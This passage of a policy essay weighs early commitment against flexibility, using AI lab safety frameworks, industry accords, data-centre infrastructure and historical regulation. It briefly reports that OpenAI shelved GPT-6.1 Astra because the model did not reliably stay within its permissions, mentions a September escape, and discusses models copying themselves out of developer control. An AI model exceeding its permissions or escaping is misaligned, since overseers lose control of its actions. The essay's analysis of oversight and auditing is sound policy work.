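Both rules came into use in cybersecurity within seven months. In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covers the August training pause. In September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on GPT-6.1 Astra.

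| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the written rules required | What OpenAI had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Security during development and safeguards before release | Whether to apply the rules before it was sure |
| 7 August | Warned that Astra might be Critical, and paused internal work on it that lacked stronger controls | Safeguards during development if the model was Critical | Whether to act on a possibility |
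| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in training meant to prepare models for release | No pause of any stated length | What to pause and for how long |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical, then released it with its full cyber abilities limited to a small group | Safeguards during development and before release | Who should get which abilities |
| After 20 September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safeguards during development for a Critical model | How much to stop, and when to resume |
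| 28 September | Was reported to have shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safeguards before release if the model was High or Critical | How reliably the model had to behave |

The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

The framework made a difference at the Critical level, because OpenAI could no longer treat an unreleased model as outside the rules. But most of the important decisions are in the last column. OpenAI decides what "sufficiently minimize" means, so an outsider can't tell whether the framework required a given pause. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI cites the September pause as an example of the choices it makes for safety, even though they put it at a competitive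 disadvantage and it doesn't know whether other labs apply comparable standards.

Incidents may also have mattered more than thresholds. The High classification in February led to no reported pause in training, while the pauses followed the July break-in and the September escape. But either the break-in or the possibility that Astra was Critical could explain the August pause, since OpenAI was dealing with both at the time.

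Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. It does not seem to have published the new version by the start of December. In the meantime, OpenAI says it now requires safety cases, the structured documentation it argued for in September, and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It admits that these requirements slow its releases. They may well be stricter than the old rules, but until OpenAI publishes them as rules, it can relax them without anyone noticing.

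### When a company will keep its promise

A promise to pause matters most when the people in charge no longer want to keep it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause costs a company $100 million if its rivals pause too, and $500 million if they carry on. Breaking the promise costs $400 million in lost customers and staff, but only if somebody finds out. Let q be the chance of discovery, B the cost of a discovered breach, and r the chance that rivals will pause. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise when:

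q × B > 100r + 500(1 − r)

| Conditions | Expected cost of a breach | How likely rivals must be to pause |
|---|---|---|
| No outside check, with a 50% chance of discovery | $200 million | Over 75% |
| An outside auditor, with a 95% chance of discovery | $380 million | Over 30% |
| The same auditor and a $200 million fine | $570 million | Any chance is enough |

An auditor therefore makes a company less dependent on trusting its rivals, and if the same auditor checks the rivals, the company has more reason to trust them. Even with the auditor and the fine, a company still loses by falling behind, and the loss from a long enough pause would outweigh the effect of both.

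Outside checks remain limited. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it follows the policy's main procedures, but the reviewers don't judge whether its models are safe. Anthropic must seek a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. Its trustees can also ask for one.

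Anthropic and OpenAI have both invited outside evaluators to work inside their companies, which should give the evaluators a better view. The evaluators also need a measure they can check. OpenAI wants shared thresholds based on perplexity, combined with other tests. But its published figures come from internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify them.

Breaking a promise can also have legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. This makes a secret breach riskier, but the developer writes the framework itself and can amend it, and a careful lawyer would advise it to promise less. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by setting minimum thresholds and safeguards themselves, but they risk doing so before anyone knows how to test for them. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that practice might be mature enough for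 such rules in about two years. Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests suggests that he was too optimistic, at least about biological risks.

Amending a promise openly seems to do much less harm to a company than breaking it. Anthropic drew a lot of criticism for version 3.0, yet investors valued the company at $2 trillion on its first day of trading nine months later. The change clearly didn't ruin the company, though it might have been worth even more if it had kept its old promise.

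It matters who can amend the promise. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice.

Anthropic relaxed some of its rules just as they became inconvenient. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and lengthened the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, when it introduced its third level of protection, it stopped requiring that level's security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Its reasons were that rushed tests were worse and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Each change is defensible alone, but the company that had to meet the rules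 also decided whether to relax them.

A company could let stricter rules apply immediately and looser ones only after six months' notice. This would prevent it from relaxing a rule in the week that a model reached the threshold, and would give customers and legislators time to object. The drawback is that the company would have to keep following a mistaken rule for six months, which is a long time in AI. A promise is also more likely to last if it is time-consistent, meaning that the company will still want to keep it when a model reaches the threshold.

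### Promises between companies

Both companies now argue that they can't solve the problem of rivals alone. On 30 November Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including compulsory testing, evaluators inside every leading company and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Hours later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards that would require companies to prove they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set limit. This would be a conditional commitment for the whole industry, but they left open who would enforce it.

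Shared promises may not satisfy people who think the safeguards fall short. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to Anthropic's hope that rivals will copy its good practices. He believes even the best company's precautions are "woefully inadequate", in which case getting everyone to match them won't be enough, especially if Anthropic's progress makes the others go faster.

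Mengesha argues that companies underinvest in planning for failure because each would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefit. Uncertainty makes this worse. In climate experiments, players had to pool enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. AI companies are in a similar position if they can't tell where a dangerous threshold lies or what their rivals will do when they reach it.

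Mengesha notes that current company policies have no explicit response to a model that copies itself out of a developer's control but doesn't manage to improve itself. International public health rules partly address a similar problem by requiring countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. AI companies could promise to notify one another and the government within, say, 24 hours of such an escape, which would burden them far less than a promise to pause.

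Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, NDTV Profit reported. Its internal controls, outside auditor and board committee could make a broken promise easier to detect. None of these specifies a level of AI capability at which a company must act, so an auditor would have to judge each company by whatever thresholds that company had set. The six companies could strengthen the accord without a new law by giving their auditors the same written thresholds and letting the auditors announce when a model crosses one.

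## When committing early is the better choice

Staying flexible works best when an organisation can act quickly once it knows more. A company can rewrite a safety policy in weeks, but power plants, chip factories and trained staff take years to prepare, so someone has to commit to them before knowing how much AI will need. Waiting for certainty in effect means going without them.

### Ordering before the need is certain

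Many new data centres will get their electricity from gas turbines, and the average wait for a turbine grew from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. A Wood Mackenzie analyst put the US average at six years in Reuters' November 2026 article *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*. GE Vernova, one of the three dominant manufacturers, was taking reservations for 2031 by July that year, as Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*.

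Even at METR's slower rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons would grow about 1,250-fold in six years. A buyer can't know what AI will need in six years, whether she orders this year or next, but waiting a year puts her further back in the queue.

Chip plants also take years to build, and a shortage of skilled workers can delay them. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began building a plant in Arizona in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it had too few skilled workers to install the equipment, though production began in late 2024. Training a radiologist takes even longer, more than a decade. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better, but hospitals were still short of them nine years later.

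The largest cloud companies have chosen to commit early. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks what four of them planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
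| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft had planned in July to spend $175 billion but lowered the figure because outside suppliers were late. Its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). So Microsoft was short of capacity even while spending at this rate.

Buying too much is also a danger. These four companies and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including some 30-year leases, though not all of it is for data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of cash left after their investments in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times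 reporting.

The research firm Gartner (2026) warns that if spending continues at the current pace, companies may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030. According to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026), data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by then to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, but Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion. Accepting a lower return wouldn't close the gap, because the spending alone is about $7 trillion. The buildings will still earn money after 2030, but most of the chips will probably be obsolete. The revenue forecast is the weak part of the argument, since nobody has a good record of predicting AI sales four years ahead.

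Under the rule for false alarms, a buyer should order a turbine when the chance of needing it is above F/(F + M), where F is the cost of an unneeded megawatt and M is the cost of a missing one. Reuters gives prices of $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt for a new turbine and $1.5 million to $1.7 million for a well-maintained used one, so a buyer who didn't need her turbine could resell it at a loss of about $0.65 million per megawatt. If each missing megawatt would cost her $3 million in lost business (an invented figure), she should order any megawatt she has more than an 18% chance of needing.

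But the shortage makes an early order look easier to reverse than it is, because she is most likely to have a spare turbine when demand for AI has collapsed and everyone else has one too. If hers were worth nothing in that case, the threshold would rise to 43%.

Buyers can commit to the slowest part of a project and leave the rest open, which is the best reply to the lead-time argument. Intel announced a chip site in Ohio in 2022, with production planned for 2025. By February 2025 it had moved the first plant's start to 2030 or 2031, partly to match demand, which it could do because it was building in stages. Some data-centre developers also avoid the queue by buying used turbines, gas engines or converted jet engines, though an analyst told Reuters that the used market is too small to make up for much of the delay.

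### Promises that change what others do

Flexibility can also undermine a promise meant to influence someone else. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he won't pay more than $16,000, but she doesn't believe him, because he would still gain by paying $19,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off. If the seller would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale, she has to take his offer.

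The bet works only if the seller knows about it and can't undo it. Schelling points out that the seller might pay the third person a modest sum to release the buyer from it. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible prices, there is no sale.

Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that governments have a similar problem even when they understand the economy and want only the public good. Suppose a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build levees there. People expect it to build levees anyway once there are houses to protect, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the levees. At each point the government does what is best in the circumstances, but the result is worse than if it had banned the houses.

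Under the adaptive speed limit on AI, a company can't exceed the cap, so it can't create a situation that forces the regulator into a decision it wouldn't otherwise make. A regulator with less control over companies depends more on them believing what it says it will do.

Suppose a government tells the supplier of claims software to add a safeguard by 2028 or withdraw the product. With invented figures, the supplier and the public would lose these amounts:

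| What happens | Supplier loses | Public loses |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier adds the safeguard | £3 million | Nothing |
| It doesn't, and the government postpones the deadline | Nothing | £5 million in wrongful refusals |
| It doesn't, and the government enforces the deadline | £10 million | £8 million in late payments |

If the government is free to postpone, it will, because enforcing the deadline would cost the public another £3 million. The supplier expects this and does nothing. But if the law makes withdrawal automatic, the supplier has to choose between losing £3 million and losing £10 million, so it adds the safeguard. The public ends up £5 million better off, and the government never has to withdraw anything.

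The threat can work even if enforcement is uncertain. If the supplier thinks the chance of enforcement is q, it will add the safeguard when 10q is greater than 3, or when q is above 30%. Each postponement probably lowers q for the next deadline. Companies that saw the EU postpone its high-risk duties may now expect another delay, and rivals that saw Anthropic drop its promise to pause have less reason to count on its other promises.

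A binding deadline is wasteful, however, if the supplier can't meet it. Let u be the chance that the supplier misses the deadline however hard it tries, perhaps because a technical standard is late. Under a binding deadline, the supplier loses 3 + 10u on average and the public loses 8u, for a total of 3 + 18u. Under a deadline that everyone expects the government to postpone, the total is 5. The binding deadline is therefore better overall only if u is below 1/9, or about 11%. The EU's standards were late, so its original deadline would probably have failed this test. A narrow exception for causes outside the supplier's control would keep most of the incentive to meet the deadline and avoid much of the waste.

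### Passing rules before habits form

The Collingridge dilemma gives lawmakers a reason to act before they fully understand a technology, since people will resist change more once they depend on it. Britain acted early on embryo research. In 1984 a government committee proposed that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. No laboratory could then keep an embryo alive that long, so the rule interrupted nobody's work. When researchers first reached 13 days, in 2016, they stopped because of the limit.

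Governments can sometimes act late and still succeed. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, points out that they forced a switch away from leaded petrol and from CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. But public health experts warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, and the United States didn't ban it for road vehicles until 1996. Petrol cars have been harder to replace than leaded petrol. Electric cars competed with them at the start of the 20th century, and scientists have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers.

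Early rules can entrench mistakes too. In 1996 the US Congress gave websites broad protection from lawsuits over what their users post, eight years before Facebook existed. Politicians from both parties have since attacked this protection, but Congress has narrowed it significantly only once, in 2018. Early rules can also fail to last. Colorado replaced its first AI law before that law took effect.

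Gans also uses a theoretical model to argue against early restrictions. In the model, scientists improve two competing technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful, and people discover the harm only through use. Suppose each advance adds 10 to a technology's value, and the harm, if there is any, subtracts 15. After one advance, a harmful technology is worth −5, and society should abandon it. After two, it is worth 5, and society should keep using it despite the harm. A government can therefore protect the public by funding research on the alternative or by improving the leading technology faster. An early ban on research rules out the faster improvement.

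Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards is better than early restrictions in many cases. A company that may have to pay has a reason to be careful while the harm is still uncertain. However, his model assumes that the harm costs no more than two advances are worth. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent one, and the case for early rules is much stronger.

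### Stable rules and faster rivals

Companies invest more readily if they expect the rules to last. Suppose a data centre earns £10 million a year. To an investor who discounts future income at 6% a year, it is worth about £167 million. If there is also a 4% chance each year that a new rule will end the income, it is worth about:

10 / (0.06 + 0.04) = £100 million

A data centre that costs £130 million would then not be worth building. Kydland and Prescott make a similar point about patents. Once somebody has invented something, the public would gain if everyone could copy it, but inventors who expected the government to allow this would have less reason to invent.

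A government can promise investors stable terms and still change what it offers later investors. From 2000, Germany guaranteed each new solar plant a fixed price for its electricity for 20 years, and offered lower prices to plants built later, as panels became cheaper. But Germans were still paying for the expensive early panels two decades later.

Companies also commit early because they fear a rival will take the market. Earlier surveys supported this fear, but they mostly covered companies that had survived. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis avoided this problem in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) by tracing the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers failed, and the companies that led each market during its early growth entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. That average isn't a reason to wait 13 years, because Golder and Tellis picked out these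 leaders by their success, and many other late entrants presumably failed.

Followers have also done well in AI. Anthropic released Claude less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion in November 2026. Moving first helps most when customers find it expensive to leave or when the first company takes something scarce. For example, a company that reserves a turbine for 2031 keeps rivals from using that turbine, though they can still build a chatbot similar to its own.

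### Five questions applied to three decisions

To decide how early to commit, an organisation needs to weigh what it would cost to exit, how quickly it will learn, how long the lead time is, how rivals will respond and how bad the worst outcome could be.

| | Software subscription | Power connection for a data centre | Publishing a model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit cost | A month's fee, if staff can still do the work | Years of minimum payments | No exit at any price |
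| Speed of learning | Weeks | Years | Months, if the developer hosts the model first |
| Lead time | Days | Up to six years, if it needs a new turbine | Days |
| Rivals' response | Little | They take the place in the queue | They may publish a similar model |
| Worst outcome | Errors that staff can mostly correct | A large financial loss | Mass deaths, if the model adds a dangerous ability |
| Sensible choice | Start now and pay monthly | Reserve early and build in stages | Wait for strong evidence |

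Long lead times and scarce resources favour early commitment. The chance to learn quickly favours starting small, and a wrong commitment does more harm if it is hard to reverse. A possible catastrophe can outweigh all these factors, so planners should check whether either committing early or waiting could cause one.

A discount for a longer term is what most tempts the customer to commit early to the subscription. If a three-year contract costs 20% less per month, its total price equals about 29 months at the monthly rate. She should sign only if she is fairly sure she will still want the product after 29 months, which is a long time when AI is changing fast.

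The power connection is the strongest case for early commitment. A developer can reserve the electricity first and order the chips last, because chips arrive sooner and go out of date faster. If the data centre never opens, somebody still has to pay for the unused equipment. Since 2025, the utility AEP Ohio has required large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The rule protects other customers from that cost and discourages developers from reserving power they probably won't need.

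Developers can't recall model weights once they release them, and the main pressure to release early comes from rivals. If a rival publishes a similar model first, the developer loses some attention, but its own release then adds less danger. Competition is therefore a poor reason to rush a release that might be catastrophic.

### A fixed aim with adjustable means

A government can often commit firmly to an aim and still revise how it gets there. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, had the ultimate objective of eliminating harmful emissions. At first, though, it only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence of the damage grew and substitutes improved, the countries tightened the schedule. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries moved their deadline up to 1996. The treaty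 let them adjust the schedule for gases it already covered without asking every parliament to ratify the change. Chemical companies knew the market for CFCs would shrink, so they had a reason to invest in substitutes before the final date was settled.

The benefits agency could divide its commitments in the same way. The law could guarantee that nobody loses housing benefit until a person has reviewed the refusal, while officials can still change the supplier, the software and the error limits. A data-centre developer could promise a town a fixed limit on noise and pollution but choose its generators later. An AI company could promise not to publish the first model that would help an amateur build a biological weapon, and improve its tests for that ability every few months.

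Whoever adjusts the means can quietly give up the aim. An AI company could keep the exact wording of its promise about biological weapons but make the test so demanding that no model ever counts as dangerous. The Montreal Protocol requires at least a two-thirds majority of the countries voting to change its schedule, so a country with a large chemical industry can't relax it alone. An AI company could likewise let outside evaluators choose the test, or at least veto changes that make it less likely to flag a model.
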